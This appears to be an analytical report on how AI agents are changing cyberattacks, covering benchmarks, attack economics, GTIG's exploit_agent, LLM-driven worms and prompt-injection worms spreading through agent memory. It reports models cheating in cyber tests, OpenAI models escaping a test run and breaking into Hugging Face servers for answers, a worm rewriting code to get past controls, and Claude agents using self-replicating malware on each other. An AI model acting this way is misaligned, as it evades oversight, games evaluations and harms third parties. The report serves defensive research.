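The two assessments may conflict less than they seem. The experts who tested Astra for OpenAI, again without its production safeguards, found that it could run code in hardened browsers and gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems. Each is one part of an attack, and an intruder might need several to take over a machine. In one of Irregular's own cases, Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine while part of the browser's protection was switched off, and a complete attack would have needed a second exploit to get past that protection. An agent could therefore defeat individual hardened components and still fail against a target that combines them.

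### How long a task agents can complete

Scores from different benchmarks do not share a scale, so several groups convert them into lengths of time. They estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, test models on tasks of many lengths, and calculate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. These lengths are human working times, and the agent itself may be much faster.

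In July 2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* estimated that the best models had a task-length horizon of six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later worked with ten security professionals and estimated a horizon of about three hours for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

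The two studies nearly agree on the speed of progress, but the task lengths they report are inconsistent. Going from six minutes to three hours requires almost five doublings, which would take at least two years at either study's rate, yet the models are less than a year apart. The studies probably used different kinds of task or timed them differently, so their rates of progress are more trustworthy than their task lengths.

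AISI has raised its estimate of how quickly models' attacking skills improve. It uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. TokenFeed reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI calls such measures inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

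### The lag of open-weight models

Closed models score highest, and their makers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Makers of open-weight models cannot do any of this for copies that other people run, so researchers also measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores.

In July 2026, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the comparison covered both separate cyber tasks and simulated networks, and the open models were much cheaper to run.

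*Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's research, lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that puts the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months. This is within AISI's range, so it isn't evidence that the gap has widened again. If it is right, the best open models in mid-October were about as capable as the best closed models were in March or April, around when AISI first tested Mythos Preview.

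Open models that trail closed models by a few months can still be much less capable. In the May results for ExploitGym, the open model GLM-5.1 solved four tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157. Defenders can use those months to fix the flaws that closed models find, if they have access to those models and install the fixes in time.

### Why scores can overstate or understate the danger

Testers usually do much of an attacker's work in advance. An ExploitGym agent starts with a known flaw in a program whose source code it can read. According to Computing, AISI gave Mythos Preview explicit instructions and access in its tests. Outside a test, an attacker must first discover which systems are vulnerable and how to reach them. The Zhuhai hacker's agent spent its session trying to do this and failed to break in.

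AISI found in July 2026 that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber tests, in 8 to 14% of cases, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. AISI regards these rates as a lower bound. When testers miss a case, they credit the model with solving a problem that it avoided. But some cheating also takes attacking skill. In about half of the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than its target. In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of an ExploitGym run and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. OpenAI (2026) took this as a sign that the abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems.

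Other test conditions make agents look weaker than they are. Most published scores are based on one attempt or a few, while an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that, on a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Limits on the length of an attempt can also lower scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new version of ExploitBench when limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

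The agent framework can also limit a model's performance. Wang and colleagues used general coding agents without special tools for exploitation and gave nearly every model the same instructions. They found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor largely because it often judged a flaw impossible to exploit and gave up early. Different instructions might have led it to keep trying. Models also had different strengths. Across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs, they solved a combined 239 tasks, far more than any one model solved alone. An attacker can use several models on the same target.

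Safeguards have a larger effect than any of these. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters stopped it before its first tool call in 88.2% of tasks, and in the rest it never got beyond reconnaissance. These results apply to a customer who makes a plain request and accepts the refusal. The scores without filters better indicate what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, or with an equally capable open-weight model.

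Real systems can also be easier targets than fresh test machines, because earlier intruders may have left a way in. RAND observed one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money.

A low score is less reassuring when the attacker can choose among many targets. ExploitGym measures how often an agent succeeds against flaws chosen for it. A spy who needs one ministry's files may also have little choice of flaws, and a 5% success rate would give the spy little chance. But a thief who will accept any vulnerable system can ignore the 95% of flaws that the agent fails to exploit and use the successful exploits against every machine with the same flaws.

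## Finding and exploiting flaws across many targets

The textbook rule is that breaking into a computer for money is worthwhile when pV > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the gain from a success and c is the cost of trying. A more capable AI agent raises p. Lowering c by using a cheaper agent can make it profitable to attack organisations that criminals used to ignore.

### Why cheaper attempts mean more victims

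Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on a certain kind of small company has a 1% chance of gaining $2,000. Each attempt is then worth $20 on average. If an attempt takes $200 of human labour, the attacker loses $180 on average and will leave such companies alone. If an agent can do it with $5 of computing, the attacker gains $15 on average. These companies are now worth attacking, even though they are no richer and no worse defended than before. An attacker who tries 10,000 of them spends $50,000, breaks into about 100 and takes about $200,000.

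Dividing both sides of the rule by V shows that an attack breaks even at a success rate of c/V. In the example, this rate is 10% with human labour and 0.25% with an agent. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts is therefore profitable, though the same success rate would lose money at the cost of human labour.

The attacker also needs an exploit, which costs the same to develop whether it hits one target or 10,000. If that cost is F and there are N targets, the campaign is profitable when N(pV − c) > F. Wang and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.5 came to about $260 per successful exploit, with standard defences switched off. At a gain of $15 per target, an attacker would recover $260 after 18 targets but would need 2,000 to recover a specialist's fee of $30,000. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, similarly says in Information Age's *Google uncovers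 AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that AI lowers the cost of work for which small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist.

Criminals also have a reason to attack many targets quickly. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explains that extortion makes it hard to keep using a zero-day for long, because the extortionist has to contact the victim, who may then investigate and report the flaw. He therefore considers rapid use the criminals' best option.

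Some attackers make their victims pay for the computing. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that intruders have run AI systems on companies' cloud accounts, leaving some companies with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. That would pay for 20,000 attempts at the price in the example. In the worst cases, the total reached $1 million.

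The simple formula leaves out the cost and time of turning a breach into money. Someone has to sell the data, negotiate a ransom or move the money, and Anthropic found that people still did this work in the cases it examined. If this work costs k per successful breach, the condition becomes p(V − k) > c, and the attack in the example stops being profitable once k reaches $1,500. Even if k is lower, a small gang may not have time to deal with 100 victims. Agents would then give it more victims to choose from without increasing its income proportionally.

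The risk of arrest also grows with the number of victims, since each can give investigators more evidence. Attackers whose own government does not pursue them may hardly consider this risk.

Competition reduces the gain, V. If agents make attacks cheap for one gang, they make them cheap for its rivals too. A company that ten gangs have broken into will not pay ten ransoms, and stolen passwords fetch less when more people are selling them. So the number of attacks may grow less than expected from the fall in costs, although this helps victims little if several gangs break in and only one gets paid.

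### The race between fixes and exploits

Attackers can develop an exploit with little effort by starting from a fix. When a software maker repairs a flaw, it publishes a new version of the program, and anyone with both versions can compare them. If the new version checks who is making a certain request, the old one probably did not, so an attacker can concentrate on that part of the program. The maker can do little about this, because owners need the fix to protect themselves.

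Language models are well suited to comparing code before and after a security patch, because they can read code and suggest why someone changed it. The comparison also involves much less code than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw. For that reason, Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on known flaws than on zero-days, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

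Publishing a fix therefore starts a race between owners installing it and attackers trying to exploit the flaw first. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program, and each week half of those still without the fix install it. If attackers take four weeks to develop an exploit, 625 organisations will still be unprotected when it is ready, compared with about 9,060 if they take one day. Owners can update sooner, but a hurried update can break a working system.

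In late August 2026, attackers were already exploiting two zero-day flaws in print-management software made by the Australian company PaperCut. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers are thought to have used language models to build their exploits, and Information Age reports that models also helped compile the list of targets. In one network, the attackers gained administrator control within minutes of entry. Neither account gives the number of organisations breached.

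When a defender's AI agent finds a flaw, its disclosure can also start a race to exploit it. In February, attackers exploited a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust that an agent from another company, Hacktron AI, had found on its own. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news story for The Record, that one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more had joined within seven. They stole data and installed further malware, including programs that mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines. The AI that Google credits in this case belonged to the researchers. Even before language models could help, attackers sometimes exploited flaws within days of disclosure, so the speed of these attacks does not show that the six groups used AI.

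Many AI-written exploits fail. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. Anyone who counted them as attacks would greatly overestimate the danger, though defenders may still have spent time working out which ones were real.

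An attacker can find out which exploits work by testing them on a private copy of the software. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google believes the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. A high failure rate matters less to such a group than to someone relying on a single downloaded exploit, because each failed test uses only a little computing.

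### exploit_agent

The November 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an attacker's system that raced to exploit flaws without waiting for a person. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found the software, which it calls exploit_agent, on a server that was open to the internet.

The system connected several language models, some run by outside providers and some run locally. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. Riley reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers, so the operator was already competing for the same machines.

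The data suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in Russian showed where to enter the access keys for the models. Google did not name a group or a government, and the comment is weak evidence of who was behind the attacks.

Otto describes the operation as the first in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion with no person involved, but the statements Otto quotes from Google are narrower. Google said that attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the automation covered finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access to organisations.

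The operator also had scripts for exploring a victim's network after first entry, but the published accounts do not establish whether an agent or a person decided when to run them, or who selected the data to steal. The tool exploit_agent could make and launch exploits unattended, but Google's evidence does not show that whole intrusions ran unattended.

The system's success rate is also unknown. According to Matthews, Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached with it, and said more generally that some AI-generated exploits failed. The stolen data shows that the operator had victims, but exploit_agent may not have been what breached their systems, because the same server held password-guessing scripts that could also have done so.

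Google has a commercial interest in the subject, and its post announcing the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes an AI security product. But Google had not been calling every use of agents fully autonomous. In September, it said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, and it changed that assessment because of exploit_agent.

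The other systems in the November report did less on their own. One intruder used CAIRN, a freely available framework, during an attack on the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of a second framework, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia for flaws between late August and early October. Riley reports that such frameworks automated individual steps of live intrusions, and that running them without restrictions leaves many traces that make them easier to detect. An attacker who wants quick access to many poorly defended websites may accept that risk, but a spy who hopes to stay inside a ministry for a year probably would not.

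### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Agents can also reach more victims by collecting credentials, since each credential may open another account. Google's September report describes a campaign from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker, probably after money, compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced the campaign.

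According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents scanned for flaws and harvested credentials, and they handled errors as they arose, without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the breached organisation's network addresses.

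Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the agents collected a credential every 11 seconds on average during the six-hour campaign. No person could do that by hand, but conventional software has long been able to collect credentials quickly. CyberInsider reports that GTIG saw nothing new in the technique and considered the campaign important for its speed and independence. Unlike a fixed script, the agents could keep going after an unforeseen error, which matters a great deal in such a short campaign.

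The published accounts do not say that AI carried out the original break-in, and the attacker wrote or chose the instructions the agents followed. The scanning and harvesting ran largely unattended, but Google said in the same September report that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system in use, so it apparently did not count this campaign as one.

The number of credentials is also a poor guide to the number of victims. One organisation can have hundreds of them, some may have expired, and an attacker may never use the rest. Claude reported credentials that did not work during the GTG-1002 campaign, so it would help to know how many of the credentials in this count the investigators tested. Without that, the figure is a better measure of how fast agents can collect material for later attacks than of the harm they did.

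### How much of the rise in exploited flaws is due to AI

Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. We would expect such a rise if AI were making attacks cheaper.

The 2025 average was typical. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) gives a total of 90 for that year, below an earlier record of 100. Attackers were already using agents in 2025, but the agents had no visible effect on the total. Even 11 a month is about a third above the rate in the record year, so the rise in 2026 began before August.

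The rise in August was probably not just chance. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady 11 a month, a given month would reach 22 or more about 0.2% of the time. But attackers often combine flaws, as they did with two PaperCut flaws in a single attack in late August. Such clusters make extreme months more common than 0.2%. Otto gives no figures for September or October that would show whether the higher rate lasted.

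The counts also depend on what investigators notice. Google warns that its totals can change as people discover past incidents. If defenders have become better at spotting zero-days, perhaps by using AI, they would find more even if attackers did nothing differently.

There is little direct evidence that AI produced the additional zero-days. In May 2026, Google for the first time identified a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with their use of the exploit. The exploit got past the second step of a two-step login, so an attacker still needed a valid password. It therefore does little to explain why the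 monthly count had already risen from eight to 11.

Google inferred AI's involvement from the exploit's code, which had unusually thorough explanations, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google was still highly confident that AI had helped with both, and noted that the flaw was a type of logic error that models find more easily than conventional scanners do. Attackers could remove such traces, or use AI only to find a flaw and write the exploit themselves. So there may be more zero-day exploits made with AI's help than Google has identified, but nobody can work out how many from the monthly totals.

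Greig reports Google's wider figures, which include known flaws: attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the rise to the rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws and not to "a flood of new zero-days".

Google's own numbers do not support the explanation that attackers turned from zero-days to known flaws. If attackers exploited 11 zero-days in each of the first seven months of 2026 and 22 in August, the total is 99, or 70% of the 141 exploited flaws. In 2025, 90 zero-days made up 71% of the 127 exploited flaws. Zero-days and known flaws would have increased at about the same rate. The comparison is rough, because Google may have used different rules for the two counts or added August zero-days after it published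 the September total.

Attackers also have more flaws to choose from. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, and AI agents helped to find some of them. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the total for 2026 had passed 67,000 by late September. The 141 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited equal about 0.2% of that total. Most disclosed flaws are of little use to an attacker, so a model that can quickly pick out the useful ones could save a lot of work even if it never finds a new flaw. Vanderlee and colleagues at GTIG consider it possible that attackers are using models this way, but they do not claim that this caused the increase.

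AI has probably contributed to the rise, but there is better evidence that it has sped up attacks on known flaws than that it has contributed to the jump in zero-days. Investigators have linked language models to the exploits in the PaperCut campaign, and exploit_agent was built around published fixes. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers mostly still go after known flaws that owners have not fixed, but faster and on a larger scale. A count of flaws barely reflects that increase in scale. The PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organisations, but its two flaws would add only two to Google's total.

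## Computer worms driven by a language model

An attacker who runs agents from one server can attack only as many targets at once as that server can handle. A worm avoids this limit because every machine it infects attacks others. Until recently, a worm could use only the methods its author had built into it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it finds. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released it only on an isolated test network.

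### How ordinary worms spread and stop

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the internet in November 1988. It guessed passwords and used flaws in common network programs. The usual estimate of about 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, began as little more than a guess. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway. The extra copies slowed machines so much that administrators noticed. Within days, they had disconnected machines, worked out how the worm operated and shared fixes.

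Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, was much faster. It used one flaw in Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single network packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak and estimated that infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Growth slowed because the copies clogged networks and few targets remained. Network operators then blocked the traffic, and owners could remove the worm by restarting the machine and installing a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

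The WannaCry worm, which locked files for ransom, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in May 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had published a fix two months before. The outbreak slowed sharply on its first day after Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher studying the worm, registered a web address it tried to contact. The worm shut down if it got a response from that address.

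Slammer and WannaCry both spread faster than computer owners could react, but each relied on a flaw that already had a fix. Neither worm could spread through a network where everyone had installed the fix.

### The spread threshold

An outbreak tends to grow when R, the average number of further machines that each infected machine infects, is above 1. If an infected machine can reach 20 others and has a 10% chance of infecting each, R is 20 × 0.1 = 2. On average, one infected machine leads to two more, those two lead to four, and the tenth generation has about 1,000. If the owner divides the network so that each machine can reach only eight others, R falls to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, even though the worm still has a 10% chance of infecting each machine it reaches. The average size of each generation then shrinks from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and so on, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 machines,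 including the first.

Because R is an average, an outbreak can die out by chance while few machines are infected. Even at R = 2, the outbreak in this example has about an 18% chance of doing so. R also falls as a worm uses up its targets. Once half of the 20 reachable machines have the worm, a new copy infects only one more on average.

Fixing a flaw lowers the chance of infection. If a worm relies on a single flaw, fixing it everywhere brings R to zero. A worm with many ways in is harder to stop. If five kinds of weakness each contribute 0.4 to an R of 2, removing one leaves R at 1.6, and owners have to remove three to bring R below 1.

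Defenders can also lower R by finding infected machines sooner. If each copy infects another machine every two days and defenders remove it after one day, R is 0.5. If they take a week to remove it, R is 3.5.

A single R can mislead when a network has different kinds of machine. In an invented case, each infected server infects on average 0.5 further servers and 3 desktop computers, while each infected desktop infects 0.5 further desktops and 0.12 servers. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak on its own. But one infected server and five infected desktops together infect 1.1 servers and 5.5 desktops in the next generation, so the outbreak grows by 10% each generation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a similar example for AI agents that can infect one another. Isolating the agents from outside and limiting what can persist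 in them lowers the overall growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381.

### The Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues built a network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and planted at least one weakness on each. The weaknesses were known software flaws or common mistakes, such as default passwords and badly configured services. The worm started on one attacking machine with no information about the network, and nobody intervened for seven days. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times.

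On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator privileges on 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The longest infection chains had seven generations, which only two runs reached, and the average was about five. Because the worm could change its own code, and therefore its logs, the researchers also inspected the hosts directly and counted only results that appeared in both the logs and the inspections.

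The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts, or 70%. The paper gives this share as 73.8%, which is the number of exploited hosts divided by the number of vulnerabilities found. The worm copied itself to 62% of the network.

If each infected machine infected about 1.5 others on average (an R of 1.5), one machine would lead to roughly 20 more infections over five generations. R was probably higher at first and fell as the worm ran out of hosts that were easy to infect.

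Most individual attacks failed, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator privileges in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failures at that stage, it chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. Once it controlled a host, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time.

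The worm made up for this by trying again, often from another infected machine. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. The worm reached well under 90% of the hosts in a week, so either it ran out of time or some hosts were much harder to attack than others. The success rates by type of attack suggest the second explanation. The worm succeeded in 63% of attacks on network services and 72% of attempts to gain higher privileges on Linux machines, but in only 34 to 49% of attacks that involved websites, stolen credentials or gaining higher privileges on Windows.

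The group also tested the worm on three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Its framework supplied public information about the flaws, including published exploit instructions for two of the three, so the worm did not have to discover them. Unlike WannaCry, which could not learn new attacks after its release, a worm of this kind benefits from every new disclosure until owners install the fix.

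Earlier tests had suggested that models could not yet replicate on their own. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it, and none could perform them all. Guan and colleagues used a much smaller model than the leading ones and credit the worm's success to their framework, which gave the model technical knowledge that small models lack. Ready-made tools handled much of the copying, though the model still had to solve problems when an installation failed. The worm needed no human help once it was running, but building it had taken a great deal of human skill.

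### Running on the victims' processors

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The worm's open-weight model, published in 2025, fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm is designed to install a copy of the model on any machine it takes over that has a suitable GPU. Copies of the worm on machines without one send their prompts to a machine running the model.

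The victims therefore pay for the computing. This reduces c in the rule pV > c almost to zero, though the attacker still has to pay to build the worm and turn breaches into money. Guan and colleagues' claim of zero marginal cost applies only to the worm's spread.

AI companies have little control over such a worm, because it runs an open-weight model on stolen processors and never contacts the model's maker. The owners of the infected networks can do more, because a copy of the worm on an ordinary machine cannot plan an attack unless it can reach a GPU. In the test network, the researchers designated only five of the 33 hosts as GPU machines. Disconnecting all five would disable the other copies, provided they could not reach a GPU elsewhere, but if even one stayed connected, the copies could switch to it.

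The 15 main runs did not fully test the use of stolen processors. The researchers pooled their 30 GPUs to answer questions from every copy of the worm, which let them run several experiments at once. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the victims' machines, the worm set up a working model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers thus showed that the worm could spread and that it could run on victims' GPUs, but in different experiments. They warn that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly than the main runs suggest.

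Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that a large model could copy itself unnoticed, since moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious. The objection is weaker for the Toronto worm, whose model is smaller and is copied only to machines with GPUs. But a model that nearly fills such a GPU's memory is still tens of gigabytes, far larger than the 376-byte Slammer worm.

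### From the test network to a real one

The test network was unusually easy to attack. Every host had a weakness and could reach every other host, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or security staff. The researchers removed other obstacles to test whether the worm could adapt to different machines. Their results are weak evidence of how it would fare on a network where most machines are well protected and staff monitor for attacks.

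Well-protected machines would slow the worm even if they never detected it. Attacking each target takes hundreds of requests to the model, and a copy that spends hours on a machine without finding a way in has less time for the others. Even on a network where every host was vulnerable, the worm took about five days to reach half of them, whereas Slammer reached most of its targets across the internet in minutes. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to speed up the worm.

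The worm was also easy to spot because the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. It left regular traces that ordinary network monitoring could check for. A criminal would presumably try to remove these traces, so the next worm may be harder to detect. But in Irregular's tests, even GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, was much worse at avoiding detection than at attacking networks. A worm that attacks fewer machines a day to stay unnoticed also has a lower R, unless it goes undiscovered for long enough to make up for the slower pace.

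Many offices have no data-centre GPUs, but the worm could still spread there by sending its prompts to infected machines elsewhere, as it did at the start of each run. It would then depend on a steady outside connection, which defenders could find and block.

It is harder to judge how much the language model added. A skilled programmer could build many of the freely available exploits for known flaws into an ordinary worm. The best evidence that the model contributed is that it exploited 55% of general weaknesses and 52% of known flaws, when the researchers gave each host equal weight. General weaknesses, such as bad settings or mistakes in a website, differ from one machine to the next, so a worm with fixed exploits would miss many of them. Testing such a worm on the same network would better show how much the model added.

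Better models could remove some current limits. Most failed exploits came from coding errors, and newer models write more reliable code. Better coding would help a worm less in a divided network, since it cannot attack a machine it cannot reach.

### Models small enough for household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of worms that would not need expensive GPUs. The researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly.

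In a second test, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

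Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A worm built on such models might double its numbers every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to about 1,000 in a month. That is much slower than Slammer, but fast enough to matter if nobody removes the worm. Owners of cheap television boxes rarely check them for malware, and nobody could shut such a worm down from a central point.

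Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that the researchers used their own software to launch the AI programs, that they told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The last objection is the most serious, because the programs did not have to break in. The Toronto worm did break in, but with a model that needed a data-centre GPU. Neither experiment shows that a model small enough to run on a group of TV boxes can both break into machines and spread.

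A criminal would also instruct a worm to spread, so that instruction matters less for judging criminal use than for judging the risk that an AI system might replicate against its developers' wishes. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* provides some other evidence on that risk. It reports that Claude agents with incompatible tasks used self-replicating malware against one another in an Anthropic test.

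### Safeguards and withheld details

Guan and colleagues ran their worm inside virtual machines and contained it with barriers in software outside those machines, where the worm could not change them. This precaution was sensible because the worm several times rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get past security controls inside the test environment. Separate barriers blocked outgoing traffic, supplied stored copies of files that the worm would normally download, and prevented it from accidentally starting anywhere else. Another program continually checked that the barriers were working.

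Before publishing, the group consulted university officials and informed several Canadian government bodies. It withheld the worm's code, parts of the framework's design, and details of the worm's tools and how it copies itself. The University of Toronto is working on a way for vetted researchers to request access. The group plans to release the test network openly so others can try out defences without having the worm.

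Withholding the code makes the work harder to repeat, but attackers still learn the main result, which is that one GPU and a freely available model can be enough to run such a worm. The researchers accepted this risk because they thought defenders needed evidence of the threat before they would prepare for it. They also recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science.

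### Malware that calls a model while running

Attackers already use malware that queries a language model while it runs. Such malware is a worm only if it also spreads by itself, and even then it may use the model only for other tasks.

In November 2025, Google described several malicious programs that use language models while running. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used one called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It queried an open-weight model, hosted by Hugging Face, for commands to collect documents and information about the computer, then ran the commands without checking them. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation. Another program, QUIETVAULT, stole software developers' credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. In both cases, the malware used the model to steal from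 a computer it had already entered.

PROMPTFLUX comes closer to a worm because it tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but its fixed code does the copying. It uses the model to rewrite the program so that antivirus software will not recognise it, and that function was switched off in the version Google analysed. Google considered PROMPTFLUX experimental and unable to break into a device or network. Because the program relied on Google's Gemini model, it was also subject to the kind of company control that the Toronto worm avoids, and Google disabled the resources connected with it.

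CLOSEDQUORUM, a more recent program, gives models a larger role. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, discovered the malware (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). It consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing an action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Using four models makes it less vulnerable to one company cutting off access, although it still depends on outside services. Choosing the next action takes more judgement than writing a command on request, but it is a separate ability from breaking into another machine and starting a copy there.

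By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a worm outside a laboratory that used a language model to break into new machines. This excludes worms in software packages and malicious text that passes between agents, which spread by other means. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large, fast outbreak, since Slammer and WannaCry were impossible to miss, but weaker evidence against a small, slow one. A worm that attacks each machine differently over several days could look like a human intruder or an agent that someone is running from outside. To tell them apart, investigators would have to find the model running on a victim's processor or trace the infected machines' requests to the model.

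## How malicious instructions spread between agents

The Toronto worm used a language model to break into machines. Another kind of worm consists only of text and spreads because agents read it, obey it and pass it on. Guan and colleagues point out that the model in this kind of worm is mainly the target of the attack, or the medium through which the text travels, rather than the planner.

The malicious text relies on prompt injection and needs no software flaw. The agent is already allowed to save notes and send messages, so the software's maker has nothing to patch, whereas Microsoft patched the flaws that Slammer and WannaCry exploited.

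### Why stored text matters most

Suppose a charity worker's AI assistant reads a report that contains hidden instructions. It saves them in its memory as if they were the worker's standing requests. A week later, the worker asks for a draft budget, and the assistant copies the instructions into it. A colleague's assistant reads the budget, saves the instructions too, and the cycle starts again.

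Without the saved copy, the infection would end with the conversation. If an agent meets one new agent a day and has a 20% chance of infecting it, a single bad reply leads to 0.2 new infections on average. If the text stays in the agent's memory for ten days, the average is 2, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. Storage also makes the cause harder to find, because someone who notices an odd line in a budget has little reason to suspect last week's report. Unlike a machine infected with Slammer, an agent stays infected after a restart because it reads its memory again.

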